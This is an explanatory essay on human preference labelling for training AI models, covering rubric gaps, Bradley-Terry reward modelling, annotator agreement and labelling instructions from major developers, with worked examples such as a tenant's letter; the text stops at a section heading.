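# Rubric gaps in human preference labelling: deciding which of two AI answers is better when the written criteria do not settle it

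## Preference labels, rubrics and reward models

Preference labelling is a step in training AI models in which people called annotators read two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers call each record a preference label, and they train models to produce more answers like the ones annotators chose. Annotators judge answers for pay or as experts in a field. They usually work from written criteria, called a rubric, which can be as short as the word "helpful" or as long as a checklist with points for every item.

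The choice can be hard even when the texts are short. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired annotators to compare summaries of Reddit posts. One post came from a woman planning her wedding. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that she will burst into tears and cause offence when she tries on dresses with her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party, because her best friend lives in another state and her sister feels entitled to a role that the writer would rather give to the friend. In Summary A, she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, she expects to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law, but the bridal party is not mentioned.

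Seven annotators compared two summaries, and four chose A while three chose B. Summary A contains an error, because the woman in the source text never says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B is accurate but misses most of what is bothering her. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair out of ten disputed ones because it shows a conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it should not be taken as typical. They ranked the criteria loosely by weight and told annotators that no firm rules governed the trade-offs, so their instructions could not have settled the disagreement.

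### From a choice to a trained model

A preference label covers one pair of answers, but a developer needs verdicts on millions of answers that no annotator will read. The usual solution is a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Stiennon and colleagues sampled pairs of summaries, had annotators pick the better one in each pair, and trained a reward model to predict those picks. They then trained the summarising model on the reward model's scores using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. They subtracted a penalty when the summarising model drifted too far from its starting point, partly because a reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data.

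*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same method to general instructions to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT models. To collect labels faster, the researchers had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields six to 36 pairs per ranking. They trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The final stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels and relied on the reward model's scores instead.

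Training on these labels has a large effect. In the Reddit work, annotators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times larger that had learned only from examples. Annotators also preferred an InstructGPT model of the same small size to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Both results measure only what annotators prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier attempt at the same kind of training, warns that a model that pleases the people who labelled its training data has fitted their judgements, which may still miss what the developers care about. OpenAI checked part of this worry by hiring a separate group of annotators who had produced no training data, and they preferred the InstructGPT models at about the same rate. That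 rules out a quirk of one team but does not make the preferences a general standard. The InstructGPT researchers described the result as alignment to a specific group of people, mostly their annotators and themselves.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. If the two wedding summaries had been labelled this way, they would have entered the data simply as a win for A or a win for B, depending on which annotator labelled them. Collecting more labels helps somewhat. Where several annotators had judged the same pairs, taking the most common verdict of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

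### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn scores from choices, a developer needs a rule that connects the two. Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, and P is the predicted probability that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 0.4 higher than B, then exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1 divided by 1.67 is about 0.60, so the formula predicts that annotators pick A about 60% of the time. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' points to predict the chance that one beats the other. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten to every score doesn't change it, so developers can set the zero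 point wherever they like.

During training, the developer uses the formula to compute the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's actual choice for each label, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. When A scores 0.4 higher than B, the penalty is about 0.51 if the annotator chose A and about 0.91 if the annotator chose B. Training then adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over all labels.

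If the data held all seven labels for the disputed pair of wedding summaries, the best prediction would be four sevenths, or 57%, which requires a reward gap of ln(4/3), about 0.29. If the data held only one of those labels, a larger gap would always make the recorded choice look more probable, so only the labels on other, similar pairs would limit the gap. The reward model can learn the pattern if annotators have settled similar trade-offs consistently, but if each has settled them differently, it learns an average that may match nobody's view.

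### Why developers adopted comparisons

The method predates chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write as a formula. One such goal was a backflip. It is unclear how to score a backflip from a robot's positions and velocities, but a person can watch two short clips and tell which looks more like one. With 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

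The clips lasted one or two seconds. An annotator could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or mark them as incomparable. The researchers counted an "equal" as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data. That was sensible for robots, but it meant that the training data had no record of the pairs where an annotator's understanding of the goal was not enough to compare the clips.

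Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when assigning absolute scores. They reported this as an observation, without giving numbers. They also tested training a reward model on scores instead, but those scores came from the simulator, so the experiment tested the training method rather than the people. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither approach was consistently better on the Atari games. I think this is decent evidence that comparisons work as a training signal, but it shows little about human judgement.

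The researchers also gave the backflip feedback themselves and knew what they wanted, an advantage most labelling work lacks. Hired annotators have to work out someone else's goal from a description. Judging text is harder still. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that similar outputs often have no clear right order, and that annotators who shared an understanding of the task and tried to be consistent still disagreed. In that study, the researchers and their hired annotators made the same choice on summaries only 46% of the time, where random guessing would have given 25%.

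### Measuring agreement

Is 46% worse than the 73% at which Stiennon and colleagues found their annotators agreeing with one another in their main evaluations? It is, but the raw figures exaggerate the difference, because two people who choose between two summaries by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

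kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. For 73% agreement on a two-way choice, with 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.23 divided by 0.50, or 0.46. For 46% agreement with 25% expected by chance, it is 0.21 divided by 0.75, or 0.28.

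Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found a similar kappa, 0.40, for chatbot answers. They had pairs of graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers for "quality", which they deliberately left undefined, and allowed "no preference" as a choice. The students made the same choice 59% of the time. Their version of kappa treats a split between A and "no preference" as a smaller disagreement than a split between A and B, so the comparison with 0.46 is loose. Kappa also does not show why annotators disagree, since careless annotators and pairs like the wedding summaries both lower it.

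Discussion may resolve some of the disagreement seen in the Reddit work. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The discussion may have supplied a criterion that the instructions lacked, or one researcher may simply have persuaded the other, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

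### Rubrics and model judges beside human comparisons

By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of training signal. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists preference feedback and rubric feedback as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer. In a direct comparison, an annotator judges each of two answers as a whole and picks the better one. In rubric scoring, a judge marks one answer at a time against listed criteria and adds up the points. The judge is often a language model, and a model may also write the rubric. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes methods in which a model drafts criteria for each question from the question and a reference answer, and developers then use those criteria as a reward.

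Much of this still depends on human choices. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that reward models that write out their judgements generalise better than traditional Bradley-Terry ones, and it trains such a model on data that includes human comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model that works through the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before it scores and ranks them. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) combines the two kinds of feedback by training one model to write rubrics and another to score answers against them, and rewarding both when the scores reproduce the order in the preference labels. If annotators settled the difficult pairs haphazardly, a model that learns rubrics from their labels is learning partly from haphazard decisions.

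### Where the criteria run out

A rubric gap is a pair of answers for which a careful reading of the rubric does not determine which is better. The gap is a conflict if one criterion favours the first answer and another favours the second, a silence if no criterion favours either, and an ambiguity if careful readers of the same criterion disagree about which answer it favours.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) define conflict and silence by scoring each criterion separately: +1 if it favours answer A, −1 if it favours answer B and 0 if it favours neither. A pair of answers is a conflict if it has at least one +1 and at least one −1. It is a silence, which they call indifference, if every score is 0. Every other pair is a consensus, where the criteria settle which answer is better. In one of their examples, "Take an aspirin" does better on helpfulness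 and "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts, so the pair is a conflict.

This scheme can sort a pair only if the verdict on every criterion is correct. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that many criteria are too vague for that, but they set this problem, called ambiguity, aside. In the wedding example, the criteria seem to conflict because accuracy favours Summary B and coverage favours Summary A. But a reader who thinks that dreading a dress fitting amounts to having doubts about it would call Summary A accurate too, and would see no conflict.

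Buyl and colleagues point out that adding criteria to a rubric may cover cases it missed but will probably create conflicts, while narrowing the criteria may remove conflicts but leave more cases uncovered. Ranking the criteria helps only if the developer can defend the ranking. The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. When one answer was more helpful and the other less harmful, the preferred answer could therefore depend on which ranking the annotators were using. This leaves open what makes one answer better when the criteria don't settle it, and how annotators can decide consistently.

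## How instructions turn helpfulness into a choice between two answers

In an invented example, a tenant tells a chatbot that the boiler broke on 3 March and that the landlord has ignored three calls, and asks for a letter to send him. Letter A asks for a repair in four polite sentences but leaves out the date. Letter B fills a page. It mentions the date and the calls, and adds that the tenant may lawfully stop paying rent until the boiler works. Withholding rent is legal in some places under strict conditions, but in others it can get a tenant evicted. The tenant never said where the flat is, so the claim is doubtful.

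An annotator whose whole rubric is the word "helpful" could defend either choice. Developers have tried to narrow that rubric, with approaches ranging from trusting annotators' intuitions to spelling out which criterion wins and when. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 2019 and 2023. Annotators then were judging much weaker models than those of 2026, but the problem of choosing between two such letters hasn't changed.

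### Trusting the annotator's intuition

Some of the earliest instructions were only a few lines long. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, annotators read a news article and picked the best of several summaries. The criteria included that a summary be "useful and a good summary in general" and make sense on its own. These criteria help an annotator reject gibberish, but not choose between two readable summaries that omit different facts.

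For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic deliberately let annotators largely decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Annotators chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and continued with the one they found more helpful and honest. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers argued that human feedback is most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked set.

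A linked page of expanded instructions gave annotators a question to ask themselves, roughly whether the reply was a thoughtful and honest attempt to help them or to find out what they needed. According to the page, the model should help as a friend or a subject expert would. Someone with a painful personal problem might need empathy, while someone with a practical question probably wanted a short answer. The page also had worked examples and a rule for near-ties. The Anthropic researchers discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators on Slack as well, so part of the working rubric was in those conversations.

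Clear guidance didn't always change what annotators did. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, and the expanded page warned that the model often invents websites, but they still often preferred replies with links that didn't work. The rule covers this case, so it isn't a rubric gap. Annotators either didn't check the links or cared more about something else.

### Ranking the criteria

Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators six criteria for a good summary, in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Essence, which means how well the summary represents the post, ranks above accuracy. That order favours Summary A in the wedding example, but the list doesn't specify how large a gain in essence outweighs a given loss in accuracy.

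The researchers expected annotators to learn through practice how to weigh the criteria against each other. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Annotators also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, which exposed unclear wording they would have missed if they had already known the story. For news articles, the researchers asked annotators to give less weight to fluency, because the human-written reference summaries had originally been bullet points.

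A ranked list of criteria can cause trouble if annotators take it literally. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template for labelling projects, has annotators rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". Read strictly, this means accuracy matters only when two answers are equally helpful, so a slightly more helpful answer would beat a far more accurate one. Presumably few developers want that, and Mercor also asks annotators to explain any trade-off they make, which would be unnecessary if the order settled every comparison.

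OpenAI went further in the instructions for its final InstructGPT evaluations, defining each criterion with examples. Helpful answers follow the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. Truthful answers avoid invented details and correct a false premise in the question instead of hedging about it. Harmless answers avoid several kinds of damage, including damage from bad real-world advice.

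OpenAI then told annotators what to do when the criteria conflict. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outrank helpfulness. An annotator should override that order only if all three of these conditions hold:

- one answer is much more helpful than the other
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task is not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

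If two answers were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators had to decide which was more likely to harm the people most affected by the task, and mark a tie if this was unclear from the task. For borderline cases, OpenAI gave annotators a more concrete question: which answer would they prefer to get from a customer assistant helping them with the task? Beyond that, they had to use their best judgement.

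"Much more" and "only slightly less" are still vague, but an annotator facing a conflict has three smaller questions to answer instead of one large one. When annotators disagree, a developer can find out which of the three they answered differently.

### Three verdicts on the two letters

Suppose annotators have only Anthropic's short instruction to choose the more helpful and honest answer. One who imagines sending the letter today may choose Letter A, because adding the missing date takes ten seconds, while checking Letter B's claim about rent against tenancy law takes an afternoon. Another who pictures a landlord who ignores polite requests may choose Letter B, and both would be following the instruction. Anthropic's expanded page tells annotators to be suspicious of strong factual claims and to expect more humility from the model on important questions. This would favour Letter A, but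 only if the annotator notices that the claim about rent is a strong one.

If helpfulness comes first, as it did when OpenAI labelled training data and as it does in Mercor's template, letter B wins because it uses the facts the tenant supplied and makes a stronger case for the repair. The doubtful claim is a lapse in accuracy, which ranks lower. An annotator could object that a letter that gets the tenant evicted is no help at all. That wider definition makes accuracy part of helpfulness, so A wins under the same ranking. Ranking the criteria therefore can't settle the choice until the developer has defined where one criterion stops and the next begins.

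Under OpenAI's evaluation rules, A wins because B makes a doubtful claim and gives what may be bad real-world advice. An annotator might well find B much more helpful, but the exception that can let a much more helpful answer win doesn't apply to legal advice.

The longest of the three instructions still leaves some ambiguity, because annotators could disagree about whether a letter about a boiler counts as legal advice. An annotator who sees it as ordinary correspondence, and who thinks the claim about rent is only slightly untruthful, could apply the exception and choose B. This ambiguity is much narrower, however, and a developer could remove it by adding one sentence about letters that mention the reader's legal rights. With the short instruction, the developer would first have to find out what the annotators were disagreeing about.

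### Imagined helpers, narrower questions and worked examples

The friend, the subject expert and the customer assistant each bring to mind many expectations that nobody has to list. Most people already know that a good customer assistant stays polite, doesn't ramble and doesn't guess about the law. But people imagine different helpers. A friend might tell the tenant to threaten to stop paying, while a housing lawyer would first ask where the tenant lives, so Anthropic's "friend or subject-expert" could support either letter.

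The choice also depends on whose needs the annotator has in mind. Anthropic's annotators wrote their own messages, so they knew what they had wanted. Most InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that an annotator who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer intended. OpenAI asked its annotators to infer the intention as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

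Instruction writers can also replace a broad question with narrower ones. OpenAI at first had annotators mark whether an InstructGPT output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Annotators instead gave an overall quality score and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. The yes-or-no questions are easier to answer, although the one about harmful advice requires some of the same speculation.

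Instructions can also narrow the definition of a criterion. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) defines coverage so that a summary loses marks both for leaving out important details and for including trivial ones. This stops annotators from assuming that a longer summary always covers more, but it also puts two opposing tests inside one criterion. Under this definition, letter A would lose marks for the missing date, and letter B might lose marks for padding.

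For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators judge helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines, and trained a reward model on each. Instructions for building a bomb could then count as helpful in one task and unsafe in the other, so no annotator had to weigh the two. For the landlord pair, annotators would probably prefer B for helpfulness and A for safety, since Meta's safety categories include unqualified legal advice. Each question is easier to answer, but Meta still has to weigh helpfulness against safety when it combines the two scores.

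Meta did settle one conflict in advance. In the safety task's data, the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. This had the same effect on the data as a rule to always choose the safe answer in such pairs, though annotators were not required to follow it. Some of the excluded labels may have been mistakes and others may have reflected real disagreement with the rule, but the remaining data can't show how many there were of each.

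Judging one question at a time is still common practice in some work. In *CoWriter* (2026), a study of writing documents with a language model, five annotators compared 30 pairs of documents this way on a five-point scale, and model judges used the same scale. The researchers averaged the annotators' scores on each question to reduce individual bias. Averaging can hide disagreements that matter for studying rubric gaps, because two annotators who strongly prefer opposite documents produce the same average as two who see no difference. Annotators given a list of questions can also be tempted to add up the ticks. One remedy is to tell them to treat the list as a cue and not to count its items.

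Worked examples help where a definition would be long and clumsy. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The assistant had no internet access, so Anthropic called an exact price of $317 a terrible response that annotators should never reward. It approved of a reply that admitted the limitation but estimated a few hundred dollars, and it rated a bare refusal as good but not quite as helpful. From these three verdicts an annotator can work out that honesty comes first and that helpfulness decides between honest answers, but not how to treat an answer that is mostly honest and very useful, which is the difficulty with Letter B.

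### Strength, ties and two bad answers

Even with good instructions, some pairs of answers are almost equally good, and developers have to decide how annotators can rate them. Meta required annotators to choose one answer and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

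Meta used the strength of each preference in training. The Bradley-Terry penalty becomes

penalty = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and m is a margin that is larger for stronger preferences. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point higher. With no margin, the predicted probability is about 0.73 and the penalty about 0.31. With a margin of 1, which is an invented value, the same gap is treated as zero, and the penalty rises to about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when an annotator found one answer significantly better. Meta reported that this improved its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

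Meta's helpfulness reward model was much less accurate on pairs that annotators rated as close on this scale. It predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time for "negligibly better / unsure", where random guessing would give 50%. As Meta's chat models improved, annotators put a growing share of pairs in that lowest category.

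That category mixes two situations. An annotator may see hardly any difference between the answers, so the criteria give little reason to prefer either, or may see large differences that conflict because some favour one answer and some the other. The two landlord letters clearly differ, but an annotator who couldn't decide between them would use the same option as one comparing two nearly identical letters. A developer who wants to find conflicts needs a separate option for them or a note from the annotator.

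Ties raise the same difficulty. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual model, had annotators in seven languages choose the better of two answers, and allowed ties but discouraged them. An annotator could call a tie because both answers were good or because both were bad. That distinction is useful to a developer because a tie between bad answers shows that the model needs work. But it doesn't record why the annotator couldn't choose, since two answers can be equally bad for different reasons.

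Anthropic asked annotators to pick a button near the middle of the scale if two replies were about equally helpful, and especially if both had serious problems, to avoid teaching the model bad habits. The researchers left the weakest preferences out of the dataset and weighted the rest equally. This protects the reward model from arbitrary choices but removes many of the pairs on which the instructions gave no clear answer. Stiennon and colleagues, however, found that low-confidence labels improved their reward model less than confident ones did but were still better to include than to leave out. Their annotators compared short summaries, so the same may not hold for open-ended conversations.

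### Reading the agreement figures

If instructions carry the developer's meaning to annotators, the two should make similar choices. The projects measured agreement in different ways:

| Project | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with one another | 73% |
| InstructGPT | annotators who produced training data, with one another | 72.6% |
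| InstructGPT | separate, unscreened annotators, with one another | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | annotators with researchers | about 63% |
| *Llama 2* | three annotators per pair, on a seven-point scale | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The *Llama 2* figure is Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance, though differently from kappa, so it isn't comparable with the percentages. It also comes from Meta's evaluation of finished models, not its training labels, and annotators in that evaluation could answer "about the same".

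Only the comparisons with researchers test whether annotators understood what the developer meant. Annotators can agree with one another because they share a habit the developer doesn't want, such as preferring long answers. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 63% for Anthropic's. With chance agreement at 50%, those figures give kappas of 0.54 and 0.26. Detailed instructions and training may well have contributed to the higher agreement. The OpenAI team introduced them because an earlier project had produced summaries that annotators rated highly and researchers did not.

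But the two projects also gave annotators very different material, which can change agreement substantially on its own. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used one set of guidelines and one group of 16 annotators for 11 kinds of task. Agreement averaged 67% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the task, a spread about as wide as the gap between Stiennon and colleagues and Anthropic. Meta's agreement scores were also lower for comparisons between models of similar quality and higher for comparisons with a clear winner. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a developer would have to give the same pairs to similar groups of annotators and change only the text, and none of these figures comes from such a test.

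Agreement figures also depend on how researchers count ties. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of publicly available training data for chatbots, pairs of annotators had an agreement score of 0.72, but they earned half a point whenever exactly one of them called a tie. If there were any such cases, scoring them as zero would have lowered the figure. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons where either person was indifferent, which leaves out some of the pairs where instructions are most likely to fail.

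Researchers are an imperfect standard too. In the OpenAI summary work, they agreed with annotators slightly more often than with one another, although the margins of error overlap. The researchers taught the annotators, who could hardly have learned a more consistent standard than the researchers had. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) points out that researchers in the earlier OpenAI project agreed with one another only 60% of the time when choosing among several summaries. It suggests having more researchers rate summaries that annotators have already labelled, to check whether some annotators agree with the researchers more closely than others do.

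Developers can raise agreement through hiring, without changing the instructions. Meta gave applicants a test of 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and they had to match its team's preferences on more than 26 to pass. Such a test enforces one reading of the criteria, although a developer could choose to record several. Strict selection may not be necessary for high agreement, since InstructGPT's unscreened annotators agreed with one another more often than its screened ones. However, both groups came from the same suppliers, and they may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

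Anthropic ran into a further problem when it tried to use agreement to measure quality. Annotators reviewed one another's conversations and rated each choice between replies. The choice became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated, so annotators who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A developer who dismissed annotators for low agreement would therefore lose some of the people who bring in hard cases.

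## What a direct comparison measures

An annotator may be able to choose between the two landlord letters without knowing how to say what makes a letter good. Scoring Letter A by itself requires some sense of what seven out of ten looks like, and writing a complete rubric requires knowing every quality that matters. Choosing only requires finding one letter better than the other, just as a traveller can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing what either weighs.

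Developers who train a reward model on choices between answers assume that an answer's quality, like a suitcase's weight, lies on a single scale and doesn't depend on what it is compared with.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to get measurements from choices like these. He began with the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples several times won't always prefer the same one. He concluded that a person's impression of a sample's quality varies around a usual value, and that they pick whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

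The law connects the distance between the two usual values to the proportion of times that one sample wins:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the usual values, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely the impressions of each sample vary. The correlation r is positive if the two impressions tend to rise and fall together. x₁₂ is the proportion of wins converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% gives 0 and 84% gives about 1.

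Suppose Letter A's usual value is one unit above Letter B's, both spreads are 1 and r is 0. The square root is 1.41, x₁₂ is 0.71, and A wins about 76% of the time. Now suppose Letter B's spread is 3, because its claim about rent sometimes strikes people as a powerful argument and sometimes as a dangerous mistake. The square root grows to 3.16, and A wins only 62% of the time, although the distance between the usual values hasn't changed. A fairly even split can therefore mean that two answers are close in quality, or that people's impressions of one of them vary a lot.

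The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish these situations. It closely matches Thurstone's simplest version of the law, which assumes equal spreads and no correlation, so a reward model trained with it would score the 62% as a smaller difference in quality. Thurstone recommended that version only for "rather coarse scaling", but he seems to have used it most often, as Bramley (2007) notes in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a review of how British exam boards use comparisons.

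Thurstone had two reasons to expect some correlation, r. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes r positive. A very good sample can also make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. He thought this contrast effect was slight for complicated things such as handwriting, and he set r to zero for practical work.

### Why a strict annotator and a lenient one can agree

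A comparison removes one common source of disagreement, which is how high each annotator sets the bar. Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978), showed this by adding a term for the judge to Thurstone's model. If F is a judge's strictness and e is the random variation in each impression, then:

impression of A = S_A − F + e_A

impression of B = S_B − F + e_B

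difference = S_A − S_B + (e_A − e_B)

F lowers both impressions equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. A lenient annotator might give the letters 8 and 7 while a strict one gives them 5 and 4, but both prefer A. Exam boards value this property because they need to compare scripts marked under different systems. Bramley describes an older method in which examiners judged each script against a mental standard, which worked only if their standards matched.

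A direct comparison cancels an annotator's strictness only when it applies equally to both answers. Andrich distinguishes this strictness from a person's taste for a particular item, which affects every comparison that includes the item. An annotator who dislikes cautious wording will mark down only the cautious letter, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove the preference. Bramley therefore says that judges may differ in severity but must share a conception of what makes one script better than another. Comparing answers directly doesn't give annotators that shared conception.

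### Qualities that nobody listed

Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that written criteria can't fully settle what counts as better in complex work. He writes about university marking, where teachers often score an essay on several criteria and add up the results. Experienced markers sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it doesn't excel on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them.

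Sometimes the marker can identify a quality that turns out to be crucial to the judgement but is missing from the published criteria. A marker who counts it breaks an implied promise to students. Published essay rubrics commonly have six to 12 criteria, while Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from existing lists without exhausting them. He also thinks that some qualities can't be put into words, because people learn to recognise them only through experience.

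Listed criteria also overlap. A marker who has scored an essay for coherence and structure may have nothing left to score under "organisation". Combinations of qualities can matter too, but simply adding up scores on six criteria ignores all 15 possible pairs. It also lets strong presentation make up for a failure to answer the question, which many markers would refuse to allow.

Sadler calls the resulting problem indeterminacy. His term is broader than a rubric gap, because his markers often have a rubric that produces a definite grade but believe the grade is wrong. Explaining the existing criteria further wouldn't help, because the flaw is in using a fixed list. He draws on conversations with academics as well as published research, so his account shows that these problems happen but not how often.

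He suggests a demanding test for any list of criteria. The list covers enough if nobody can find outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or work that scores well on every criterion but isn't good. A developer could look for such counterexamples among pairs where annotators' overall choices contradict the rubric.

An annotator who departs from the rubric may have noticed a real merit, but may also be acting on a prejudice. Sadler himself acknowledges that markers making overall judgements favour students they like, judge a middling essay differently after a run of excellent ones, and may be biased by race or gender. A rubric at least lets people object to its criteria. If a developer proposed awarding points for a confident tone, colleagues could ask why, but an annotator can reward the same tone in a direct comparison without anyone noticing.

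Statistical checks catch some prejudices. Bramley describes how analysts look for judges who make surprising choices unusually often, such as picking answer B when the fitted scale gives answer A a 90% chance of winning. But if all the judges like a confident tone, none of them will stand out, and the scale will partly measure how confident an answer sounds. Thurstone recognised in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that when nothing outside the judgements can show which ones are correct, the proportions show only how many judgements are alike.

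Scoring against criteria doesn't reliably keep prejudice out either. According to Sadler, markers who trust their overall impression often adjust the scores on individual criteria until the total matches it. Any prejudice in that impression then affects the final grade, while the criterion scores appear to justify it. When an annotator prefers an answer for a quality the rubric leaves out, the developer still has to decide whether that quality should count.

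### Does quality fit on one scale?

If quality lies on a single scale, results from some pairs predict results from others. Suppose A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time. In both cases the odds are 62 to 38, or about 1.63 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula these odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of about 2.66 to 1, which is 73%. The simplest version of Thurstone's model also gives about 73%.

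If A beats C only 50% of the time, the scale has failed a test, unless the shortfall is due to chance. With 20 labels per pair, the shortfall is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100 labels per pair, it is about 2.8 standard errors, and a developer should look for another explanation.

An individual's preferences may run in a circle. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) offered people choices between gambles in a series, each with a slightly smaller prize than the last but slightly better odds. Between neighbouring gambles, most of his participants took the bigger prize because the odds looked almost the same. Between the first and last gambles, the difference in odds was obvious and they took the safer one. Annotators could do something similar with a series of letters, each with one more useful fact and a little more padding than the last.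 They might prefer the fuller letter at every step and still prefer the first letter to the last.

Tversky chose his participants because they had shown signs of this pattern in an earlier session, so his result doesn't show that the pattern is common. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that most such data could also come from people whose preferences are consistent at any one moment but change between trials.

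A group can produce the 50% even if every member is perfectly consistent. Imagine 100 annotators who rank three answers as follows:

| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 24 |
| B, C, A | 38 |
| C, A, B | 12 |
| A, C, B | 26 |

Of the labellers, 62 prefer A to B, 62 prefer B to C, and 50 prefer A to C. No single set of scores can reproduce all three results, even though nobody made a mistake or changed their mind. A reward model trained on these labels must therefore get at least one of the results wrong.

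Thurstone saw that moving from one judge to a group required the extra assumption that the group's impressions were normally distributed. He thought this was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features of the sample split the group. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, make a similar point about language models. They simulated 32,768 comparisons by an annotator who followed the Bradley-Terry rule, and a small neural network trained on the choices recovered the annotator's preferences. They also found that training can produce badly adapted models when it assumes a different rule from the one annotators follow, and they warn that annotators with diverse viewpoints could cause this problem.

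The single scale works well for some material. In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, Kate Hevner (1930) applied the simplest version of Thurstone's model to handwriting samples, and the predicted proportions differed from the observed ones by less than 0.03 on average. But handwriting samples are much more alike than chatbot answers are. A good fit also shows only that the choices are consistent with one scale, which could be neatness when the researcher wanted to measure legibility.

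### Seeing two answers together or one alone

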